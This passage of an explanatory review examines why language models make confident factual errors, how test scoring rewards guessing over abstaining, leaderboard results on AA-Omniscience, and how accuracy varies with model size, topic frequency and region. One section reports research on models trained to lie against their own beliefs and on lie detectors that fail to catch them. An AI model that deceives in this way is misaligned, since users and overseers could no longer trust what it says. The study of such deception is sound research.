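Chance also doesn't explain the confident errors well, because the same questions tended to cause them in both versions. For Llama on trivia, 27% of the questions that caused a confident error in either version did so in both, compared with less than 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Simhi and colleagues found that methods that filter out uncertain answers missed many of these errors.

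A follow-up, *HACK* (2025), therefore sorts errors by whether the model has the knowledge and by how certain it is. This helps separate two kinds of confident error that look alike to a user. The model may have learned a falsehood, or the prompt may have caused it to answer wrongly even though it had stored the right answer. Simhi and colleagues studied only the second kind, and semantic entropy can fail to detect either.

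### Signals, beliefs and what the model does with them

A probe's high score may reflect shallow clues rather than the model's beliefs. Showing that the probe detects a belief requires cases in which the belief and the model's output clearly differ.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to state the opposite of what they believed. He confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading the models' thinking and checking that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. In an easier test, he prompted 31 openly available models to lie, and all four of his lie detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained models. Only a judge that read the models' thinking did well, with an accuracy of 82% averaged over lies and honest statements. It did well partly because Cooney had chosen models whose beliefs were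 readable in their thinking. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

These results show that a signal can predict correctness in ordinary use without being a reliable record of belief, which both sides of the dispute can accept. A model's familiarity features can affect whether it answers even if the model has no beliefs. The results don't show that probes fail to predict wrong answers about birthplaces, because lying differs from making a factual error.

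Researchers can also test how well a model uses such signals from its answers alone. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models without thinking on 3,000 questions that the models should have been unable or unlikely to answer. Some were about invented things or events after the model's training, and others asked for obscure facts or for a value missing from a supplied document. They borrow a distinction from psychology between monitoring (assessing what one knows) and control (acting on that assessment). They measured monitoring by how well a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy when it did answer, and control by how often it declined or hedged.

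Models that were better at one were not reliably better at the other, although 14 models are too few to rule out a connection. Their combined scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 out of 1, even though nearly all of them could find information in a document when it was there. A model may make a claim about an invented person without any qualification, then express low confidence in that claim when asked.

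## Why models guess instead of abstaining, and how far this has changed

A language model can answer even when it has a signal that it is unsure. When it lacks a fact, pretraining favours a false statement over "I don't know", because people seldom write down what they don't know. Developers could correct this in post-training, where they decide what to reward, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they mostly reinforce guessing because the usual tests reward it.

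### Why a guess scores better than an abstention

Tests usually give one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. A model whose best answer has a probability q of being right therefore earns q points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so answering is better whenever q is above zero. Kalai and colleagues imagine two similar models, one that abstains when unsure and one that always guesses. The model that always guesses scores higher, even though the other never states a falsehood.

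They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold. The average score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if q is greater than t. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, as much as a right answer earns. At t = 0.75, it costs three points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The table shows the average score for answering three questions, including the earlier ones about Marie Curie and the invented clerk Edwin Harcastle.

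| Chance that the best answer is right | No penalty | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (Curie's birthplace) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 9% (Harcastle's birthplace) | 0.09 | −0.82 | −2.64 |

Abstaining always scores zero, so a model should answer the question it has a 60% chance of getting right when t = 0.5 and decline it when t = 0.75. Some human exams use similar penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

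Developers choose between versions of a model by their test scores, and they may also use the same right-or-wrong scoring as the reward in reinforcement learning. In a common form of this training, the model produces several replies to one question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

Suppose a model replies 20 times to a question about an obscure person's birthplace. It declines ten times and guesses ten times, once correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and any other reply earns zero, the average reward is 0.05. Abstentions score below that average, so training makes them less likely and reinforces only the lucky guess. If each wrong answer instead loses one point, the average falls to −0.4. Abstentions are then above average, so training makes them more likely.

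Kalai and colleagues checked how ten widely used tests treat abstentions. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA (multiple-choice science questions), two sets of mathematics problems and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software. The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates replies to users' requests from 1 to 10. Judging by its rating guide, "I don't know" may still score lower than a "fair" reply containing hallucinations. Language models grade four of the ten tests, so a convincing wrong answer may sometimes earn a point.

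"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding more hallucination tests is unlikely to help much. One test is enough to discourage a habit such as opening replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word hardly affects a model's other scores. But a model that begins to abstain loses points on nearly every established test. The paper therefore proposes that those tests penalise wrong answers and state in their instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. A single model could then adjust its behaviour and do well under both heavy and light penalties. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model does best when penalties are heavy, and a model that guesses more readily does best when they are light.

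The case for penalties is stronger for factual questions than for some other tasks. If a software repair fails its tests, the programmer can discard it and try again. When they announced their own test, Jackson and colleagues accepted that coding attempts are useful even if they might not work, but said that factual information "should never be made up".

The survey shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much guessing it causes. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

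### What post-training does to calibration

Right-or-wrong scoring can also make a well-calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a base model gives the four options in a multiple-choice question probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and options with these probabilities are right that often. If it samples its answer from these probabilities, it will be right 30% of the time (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01). If training moves all the probability to the first option, it will be right 40% of the time. Its score improves, but it now assigns 100% probability to answers that are right only 40% of the time.

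This could explain why GPT-4's calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, although OpenAI's plots don't identify the cause.

An assistant that abstains is miscalibrated in the sense used in the pretraining proofs. But its confidence can still match how often its answers are right, and it needs this kind of calibration to decide when to abstain.

Post-training on ratings from people or other models also reduces hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, according to evidence cited by Kalai and colleagues. Raters can often recognise a well-known misconception, but few would notice a wrong birthplace for an obscure clerk.

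Teaching a model new facts after pretraining may encourage it to guess. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gekhman and others, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, which examined fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). When the examples contained information new to the model, hallucinations at first decreased but later increased.

One possible explanation is that such examples teach the model to guess as well as teaching it facts. An example stating that the clerk Harcastle came from Canterbury rewards the model for naming a town when nothing it has stored supports the answer. After thousands of similar examples, the model may name a town for any clerk.

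### A test that deducts points for errors

Jackson and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience to penalise wrong guesses. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer without web search or other tools.

An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed unclear ones. For example, one draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so the revised question specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The system also removed a question about the exact date the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions could bias the results for OpenAI's models.

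A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention or partly correct answer counts as zero:

index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

The penalty is equivalent to a threshold of t = 0.5. However, the instructions say only that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, without stating the size of the penalty. The test therefore uses the penalty Kalai and colleagues proposed but omits the stated threshold.

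The index combines knowledge with willingness to abstain. If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, which is the share of questions not answered correctly that drew a wrong answer, then

index = 100 × [A − H × (1 − A)]

Any two of these figures determine the third. For example, Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48% in November 2025, so it answered about 31% of all questions incorrectly and had an index of about 5.

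### Gains in knowledge and gains in abstention

In November 2025, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had an index above zero among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. The others gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. They must have answered many questions that they were more likely to get wrong than right, and would have scored better by declining those.

Artificial Analysis has since updated the leaderboard as developers released new models. The table tracks several leading models, and its dates are approximate, based on the models and test versions listed at the time. Where Artificial Analysis gave only two of the three measures, the third is calculated from the formula above and may be off by a few points.

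| Date | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Early March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 90% | 16 |
| Early March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
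| Late April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Early September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Around November 2026 (v1.1) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Around November 2026 (v1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro almost entirely by abstaining more. In the March 2026 results from Jackson and colleagues, its accuracy was less than one point lower, but it gave wrong answers to 22% of the questions instead of 40%, so its index was 33 instead of 16. A ranking by accuracy alone would have put the older model slightly ahead.

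GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the April leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues, at 57%, but its index was only 20 because it gave wrong answers to 37% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest index, at 33. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, led in early September with an index of 44. Other models took the top three places for accuracy, so GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was at most about 65%. Its hallucination rate was therefore at most about 64%, compared with 86% for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI's models had also begun to abstain more.

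Anthropic's progress came from gains in its models' knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly in Jackson and colleagues' September results, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus ten months earlier. But when it didn't give the right answer, it was more likely than the older model to give a wrong one instead of abstaining. If this hallucination rate had stayed at the older model's 48%, Claude Fable 5.1 would have answered about 16% of the questions wrongly instead of 24%, and its index would have been about 51. The comparison is imperfect because the two models fail on different questions, and the ones the newer model fails on are probably harder.

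The latest results are on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. It lists version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, the company's combined score from several tests. Raschka's online gallery of language models has a snapshot of the previous version from 24 October 2026, and he added version 5.0 scores on 1 November, so the leaderboard probably dates from late October or later.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 of the test has only 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had made public and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones. It warns that scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new version, but Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 to 46.

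The two models from version 1.1 in the table answered the same questions, so they can be compared directly. Claude Fable 5.1 gave about nine more right answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has the higher index because it declines to answer far more often when it lacks the answer.

The model with the highest index also varied by domain. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A model can lead a domain by knowing more about it or by guessing less, so these rankings don't show which model knows the most about law or health.

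### Whether better scoring would be enough

The two Gemini models show that a developer can greatly reduce errors without a large loss of accuracy. The newer model gave almost as many right answers as the older one, whereas declining questions at random would have removed right answers along with wrong ones. This suggests that many of the older model's wrong answers were avoidable guesses, although newly learned facts might have made up for some right answers lost by declining.

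This comparison doesn't prove that scoring caused the improvement. Google may have had other reasons to make the model more cautious, and the two models may differ in other ways. The newer model may also guess more when users ask questions without the test's instructions.

A model can also abstain too much. One that declined every question would score zero on the index, which would have placed it fourth of 36 models in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers, which would lower the threshold t from 1/2 to 1/3. No model came close to declining everything. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

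A low hallucination rate is an even weaker measure of usefulness than the index. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 1%. Another model of that size, Gemma 3 1B, had answered under 4% of the questions correctly in March. If MiniCPM5-1B answered about as few correctly, it must have declined to answer nearly all of them.

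Grok 4.20, with a hallucination rate of 17%, may be a milder example of this loss. It wasn't among the top three models on the April index, where third place scored 20, so its accuracy was at most about 32%, compared with 39% for Grok 4 in November. The newer model either declined questions that the older one would have answered correctly or knew less.

Caution is worth the lost answers only if wrong answers do enough harm. On the latest results, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 54 to 46 with a one-point penalty, and by about 45 to 2 with a three-point penalty. Someone who checks every answer might reasonably choose Claude Fable 5.1, but someone who acts on unchecked answers would be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon. Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect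 the likely harm, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the question and the user.

Even the right penalty for wrong answers helps only if a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it should have 60% confidence in each. With a confidence threshold of t = 0.5, it will answer everything and make 40 errors, and with t = 0.75, it will decline everything.

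Now suppose the model has an internal signal that flags 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If it declines whenever the signal appears, it will give 54 right answers and eight wrong ones. This is a large improvement, but a higher penalty can't separate the remaining eight errors from the right answers. About 87% of the 62 answers are right, so at t = 0.9 the model would do best to decline all 62 questions as well. Avoiding more errors while keeping the 54 right answers requires a better signal. Errors that a model makes with high certainty are particularly hard to remove this way.

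Kalai and colleagues suggest a test of whether a model acts on its confidence, a property they call behavioural calibration. Researchers would state different confidence thresholds in the instructions and compare the model's accuracy and error rates at each one. A behaviourally calibrated model would answer when its chance of being right is above the threshold and otherwise decline. They leave open whether existing models do this.

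Artificial Analysis has partly followed the advice to include abstention in mainstream scores. In version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and the "non-hallucination rate" (one minus the hallucination rate) for 5%. The index also includes HLE-Diamond, a revised version of one of the ten tests in the survey by Kalai and colleagues. Models are told to give a confidence score on this test, but the index counts only whether the answer is right.

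A score that rewards a low hallucination rate can fall when a model gets one more question right. Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 would answer 68 correctly and 22 incorrectly, and would not fully answer the other ten. This earns it 6.80 points for accuracy and 1.56 for avoiding hallucination, or 8.36 in total. If it replaced one abstention with a right answer, its accuracy points would rise to 6.90. But the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, so it would rise from 22/32 to 22/31. The points for avoiding hallucination would fall to 1.45, and the total would fall to 8.35. Deducting a fixed number of points for each wrong answer avoids this problem.

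Scoring each reply as right, wrong or declined also misses useful forms of uncertainty. In an example that Jackson and colleagues give to the grading model, the question is which philosopher first proposed a certain thought experiment. The reply is that the answering model doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply counts as not attempted and scores zero, the same as a reply that names nobody. Training only on this score would not reward a model for offering the two names, even though they would help a reader look for the answer.

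## How accuracy varies with topic and model size

Researchers have mostly tried to explain why a model gets some facts wrong more often than others by looking at how often the training text mentions each fact and at the size of the model. The domain rankings on AA-Omniscience don't explain this difference, because they compare models with one another.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

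Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that might support the answer to a factual question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough, since when the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained some relevant information.

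When the two names in a question appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer depended on how often either name appeared alone, so it was no higher for famous names. This fits the earlier example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher to whom Claude 3.5 Haiku attributed a paper he didn't write.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by looking at people who answered the same questions with the background text in front of them. These people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained two models of 4.8 billion parameters, one of them without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents greatly reduced accuracy on questions that originally had many, but made little difference on questions that had few, which both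 models answered poorly. The second model was slightly worse overall because it had about 30% less training text, but the experiment is still much better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) tested ten models on 14,000 questions and used the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page to estimate how often people write about it. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with six billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion 16%, and a version of the much larger GPT-3 19%.

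Even these low scores include correct guesses. A model can often infer a person's country from their name, and Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about countries was high and unrelated to the subject's popularity. A model can also answer "red" to any question about colour. So a right answer about an obscure subject is weaker evidence of a stored fact than a right answer about a famous one.

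Kandpal and colleagues were more positive about size because they found that each tenfold increase in parameters added a similar number of percentage points, even on rare facts. But the gain was small, and they estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The paper's introduction instead gives 10¹⁵ parameters for competitive accuracy, a thousand times fewer, which suggests that such extrapolations are very uncertain.

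### A formula for scholarly references

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and topic frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and got 8,913. The topics ranged from "Health" and "Climate change" to "School dropout prevention in rural areas". To estimate how much text on a topic each model was trained on, they counted the works on that topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly literature.

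An automated service, SourceVerify, compared each reference with catalogues of real publications. Its score for authenticity gives the title and the identifier (such as a DOI) a weight of 0.25 each, the authors 0.20, and the year and the journal or publisher 0.15 each. A matching field counts as +1 and a contradicted one as −1, with values in between for partial or unconfirmed matches. Missing fields don't count. Suppose a reference has the right title, authors and year but the wrong journal, and no identifier. Its score is

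(0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60

The researchers multiplied this by a relevance score of 1, 0.5 or 0 from another language model and called the result "quality". A genuine paper about something else therefore scores zero.

They then fitted a formula to 16 models from four families, with between one billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The constants only make sense if P is in billions. With the full number of parameters, the formula would give even the smallest model a nearly perfect score on every topic.

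For a 405-billion-parameter model and the topic of climate change, which has 1.2 million works, the sum in brackets is 3.86 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 1.47, and σ(1.47) is 0.81. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
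| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 |

Under this formula, a model has to be about twice as large to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works. The formula predicts the same score for the 405-billion-parameter model on rural school dropout as for a 15-billion-parameter model on climate change.

The largest model with a known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, close to the prediction, and 0.43 on rural school dropout, below the prediction. Mixture-of-experts models like this one, which use only some of their parameters for each token, tended to fall below the curve.

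Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach a quality of 0.90 on the rare topic, but their published constants give a lower figure. A quality of 0.90 requires a sum of 2.20, so log₁₀ P = (2.20 + 5.19 − 0.69) ÷ 1.48 ≈ 4.52, or about 33 trillion parameters. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, but neither figure is precise. Changing the constant 1.48 by its standard error of 0.09 in either direction, with the others fixed, gives a range of about 18 to 66 trillion.

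The contrast between 0.90 and 0.43 also comes from only ten references on each topic. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's quality had almost no correlation with the number of works (0.02, where 1 would be perfect). Its quality averaged 0.85 overall, so the 23 topics other than the one at 0.43 must have averaged about 0.87. For this model, the evidence suggests a sharp drop on one very obscure topic more than a steady decline. A steady decline is clearer in most other models. The correlation was positive for 37 of the 38 models, with a median of 0.55.

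### Signal and interference

The formula comes from an idea about how a model stores facts. A model has far more facts to store than it has independent directions in its activations, so it must give them overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition. When the model looks up one fact, the others add interference:

readout = signal of the fact + overlap with all the other facts

In a space with N dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. Smith and colleagues assume that a model recalls a fact if the fact's signal is stronger than this overlap, and that facts that appear more often in training have stronger signals.

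Suppose a rare fact has a signal of 0.05 and a common one 0.2. With 100 dimensions, the model recalls only the common fact, but with 10,000 it recalls both because the interference is weaker. A larger model can therefore recall a rare fact without having a stronger record of it.

To get from one fact to a whole topic, Smith and colleagues assume that the frequencies of facts follow a power law, in which a few facts are very common and most are rare. They also assume that the signal grows as a power of frequency, and that the number of usable dimensions grows as a power of the number of parameters. The share of facts the model recalls is then a power of P times a power of S, and taking the logarithm turns this product into the sum in the formula. The S-shaped curve keeps the result between 0 and 1, but they chose it for convenience rather than deriving it.

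The data can't test these assumptions separately. The shape of the curve isn't strong evidence for them either, because a straight line in the two logarithms explains 57% of the variance, almost as much as the curve's 60%.

The citation counts of the papers that the models recalled correctly are better evidence. If common facts have stronger signals, a small model should recall mainly famous papers, and a larger model should also recall less famous ones. The genuine papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, the median roughly halved with each tenfold increase in parameters. This comparison doesn't depend on the number of works on a topic, although citation counts are also only a rough guide to how often the training text mentions a paper.

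### Templates, corrupted references and saturation

Both the kind and number of errors change along the curve. At the bottom, models fill in a template. SourceVerify could confirm only 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B produced. Eight of the model's nine references on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and a "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

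In the middle range, models often name a real paper but get the journal, year or a co-author wrong. Accuracy rises gradually with model size. SourceVerify fully confirmed 30% of the references from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 63% with 70 billion and 72% with 405 billion. The share it couldn't confirm at all fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%. Some references in the middle range may be inventions that happen to resemble a real paper, and the score can't always distinguish these from inaccurate recall of one.

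At the top of the accuracy range, more parameters or more works make little difference because nearly everything is already right. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had average scores between 0.76 and 0.81, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's 0.85 suggests that the limit is higher.

Both views of factual errors describe part of this curve well. A program that puts a Smith in every bibliography is producing text that looks like a reference, much as Hicks and colleagues describe. "A mostly reliable system with gaps" fairly describes the largest models on well-covered topics. The middle range fits neither view as neatly, because a model that gives the right title and authors with the wrong year has part of the fact and fills in the rest.

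### How far the formula can be trusted

Size alone accounts for 42% of the variance and the number of works adds 18 points, so the formula leaves 40% unexplained. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 on average and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05, although they have the same number of parameters, so training must matter a great deal. Smith and colleagues treated the 384 combinations of model and topic as independent. They acknowledge that results from one model, or from related topics, will resemble one another, so their standard errors understate the uncertainty.

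The number of works on a topic may measure how many papers a model can choose from, as well as how often the training text mentions them. A model that has to list ten papers on climate change can choose the ten it recalls best from more than a million, but for rural school dropout it has only 32 to choose from, by OpenAlex's count. The rare topic would therefore be harder even if every paper had an equally strong signal in the training text. The researchers recognise that S combines how often the training text repeats each fact with how many facts there are.

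The researchers didn't vary the training data themselves, so other differences between the models could explain some of the pattern. They also tested only one English prompt and one kind of fact, references. References have a fixed format and may be unusually common in training text, so the constants probably don't apply to facts about birthdays or battles.

Matthew Smith, one of the paper's authors, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The other four authors compared its verdicts with human ratings, excluding his. The verdicts matched the ratings in 94.4% of cases, and all 17 mismatches were real papers that the software couldn't confirm. It never marked an invented reference as real, so the models' scores are more likely to be slightly low than too high. The team also published the data for the open models, which others can check.

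*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested how model size affects accuracy on other kinds of fact, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The questions covered topics such as the founding years of institutions and the work of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which explained 91% of the variance in accuracy.

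Li explains this by the amount of information a fact contains. If an institution could have been founded in any of about 500 years, storing the right one takes about nine bits. Earlier experiments suggest that a model stores two to four bits per parameter, so each year takes up a few parameters' capacity. Better training can teach a small model to reason more efficiently, but the model still can't work out an arbitrary year by reasoning. In line with this, newer open models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error.

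The 91% partly results from how Li selected the questions. He used several models as reference points and dropped any question that a weaker one got right and a stronger one got wrong. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also removes evidence that would count against accuracy rising steadily with capability. The finding about newer models is less exposed to this problem because it compares models of equal size.

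### Countries

Frequency also varies by place. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics on about 200 countries, such as population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions. They measured the error as

|answer − true value| ÷ the larger of the two

so an answer of eight million for a country of ten million has an error of 0.2. The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. All 20 models did worse on some regions than others, and 15 of them did worst on Sub-Saharan Africa.

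Some of the difference may come from how easy the figures are to guess. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, for example, so a model can answer "100%" without having stored anything about that country. The error measure also gives more weight to a miss of a given size when the true value is small. If a poor country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5, but the same 0.1-tonne miss for a country that emits ten tonnes gives an error of about 0.01. Neither effect is likely to explain the gaps across so many statistics.

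Later tests found similar patterns, though they measure slightly different things. In *TiEBe* (2025), which has more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, models recalled more about countries with higher incomes, higher human development and more years of schooling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States, but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests whether models can produce complete lists of facts, models of all families and sizes did worst on African and Asian content. They did as well on South American content as on North American and European content, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation. North American content makes up 78% of that test, so poor results on African and Asian content have little effect on the overall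 score.

The same model may be much less reliable for someone who asks mainly about Ethiopia than for someone who asks about the United States.

Moayeri and colleagues leave the cause open, though rarity is the obvious explanation. The World Bank publishes its statistics for nearly every country, and developers probably trained many of the models on them. Some models named the World Bank as their source, but 650 such answers had an average error of 0.465, no better than the rest. If the training text contained the right figure for every country, the models failed to store or recall some of them. They may have stored and recalled the figures for rich countries better because those figures were repeated more widely. When one company's model could search the web, its error fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between income groups nearly disappeared.

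### Whether rare facts are missing or out of reach

The capacity account, held by Smith and colleagues and by Li, is that models get rare facts wrong because they have too few parameters. The recall account, which Calderon and colleagues base on WikiProfile, is that strong models have already stored most rare facts but can't produce them when asked. Calderon and colleagues conclude that future gains may depend less on scale than on better use of what models have stored. A developer who accepts the capacity account would build a larger model or let it search for documents, while one who accepts the recall account would work on post-training and thinking.

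The two accounts are based on different kinds of facts. Even the rare facts in WikiProfile come from Wikipedia, which other websites copy widely. A reference to a little-known paper on rural schools may appear in only a handful of places, and a model has to store several parts of it exactly.

Both tests included some of the same models. Gemma 3 27B had encoded about three quarters of the WikiProfile facts, but its references had an average quality of only 0.22. GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts, and its references scored 0.76. The two tests use different scales, so the gaps between their scores mean little. But both findings can be true, because a model can encode most of an encyclopaedia's facts and still be poor at producing references.

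The tasks differ too. WikiProfile asks for particular facts and tests separately whether the model has stored them. Smith and colleagues let each model choose its own references and didn't test what it had stored. A model that can't recall one paper on climate change can list another, so its score doesn't reflect the failure. When a model lists an invented paper, the score doesn't show whether it had never stored a suitable real one or had stored one but couldn't recall it. Li asks for particular facts but, like Smith and colleagues, measures only the final answer.

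Larger models are more accurate, but that doesn't settle the question either. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that size mainly increased how many facts the models stored, and that failures to recall stored facts made up a growing share of the errors. This fits the view that limited storage capacity causes errors in models of up to 27 billion parameters, but it doesn't show that storage still limits the strongest models.

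The interference account is partly an account of recall. In it, a rare fact may leave a trace in the model that is too weak to stand out from the others. A prompt that resembles the original text might strengthen the signal enough for the model to produce the fact, as the passage about Oasis does in WikiProfile. Smith and colleagues attribute the weak trace to limited capacity, while Calderon and colleagues would count the same fact as encoded if the passage led the model to produce it. For such facts, the two accounts describe the same condition in different words. They still differ on facts that leave no usable trace, which no prompt or amount of thinking could recover.

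The effect of thinking hints at which case is more common for references. On WikiProfile, thinking helped models recall many of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. In the tests by Smith and colleagues, it didn't reliably help. With thinking on, average quality rose from 0.05 to 0.11 for Qwen3 8B, but fell from 0.23 to 0.17 for the 14-billion-parameter version and from 0.29 to 0.21 for the 32-billion-parameter version. This would be expected if many of the references were never stored. But the evidence is weak because the tests covered only three models from one family, and the researchers couldn't use the same sampling settings with thinking on and off.

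A more direct test would apply the WikiProfile method to references. Researchers could give a model a passage that cites a little-known paper, cut off just before the title or year, and see whether the model completes it correctly. If Gemma 3 27B could do this for many papers it never lists when asked, its invented references would mostly come from failures of recall; otherwise, they would mostly come from gaps in knowledge.

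## How accuracy varies with the prompt

The prompt can determine whether a model recalls a fact it has stored. For example, a model may correctly complete a passage about where Oasis first played but fail when asked the question on its own. A prompt can also change the answer without making the fact harder to recall. A model might answer "the Boardwalk" when asked where Oasis first played, but agree with a user who writes "I'm sure it was the Haçienda".

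These two effects support different views of factual errors. A model that succeeds once the prompt resembles its training text seems to store facts that it can't always retrieve. If its answers shift with a user's opinion or a length limit, it seems more like a program that produces whatever fits the text so far.

### Rewording the question

Early language models often changed their answers when researchers reworded a sentence. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tested BERT and similar models, which fill in a blank instead of continuing a text. They collected 328 sentence patterns that express 38 kinds of fact in different words. For example, a consistent model should name the same channel for the television series *Homeland* whether the sentence reads "premiered on" or "originally aired on".

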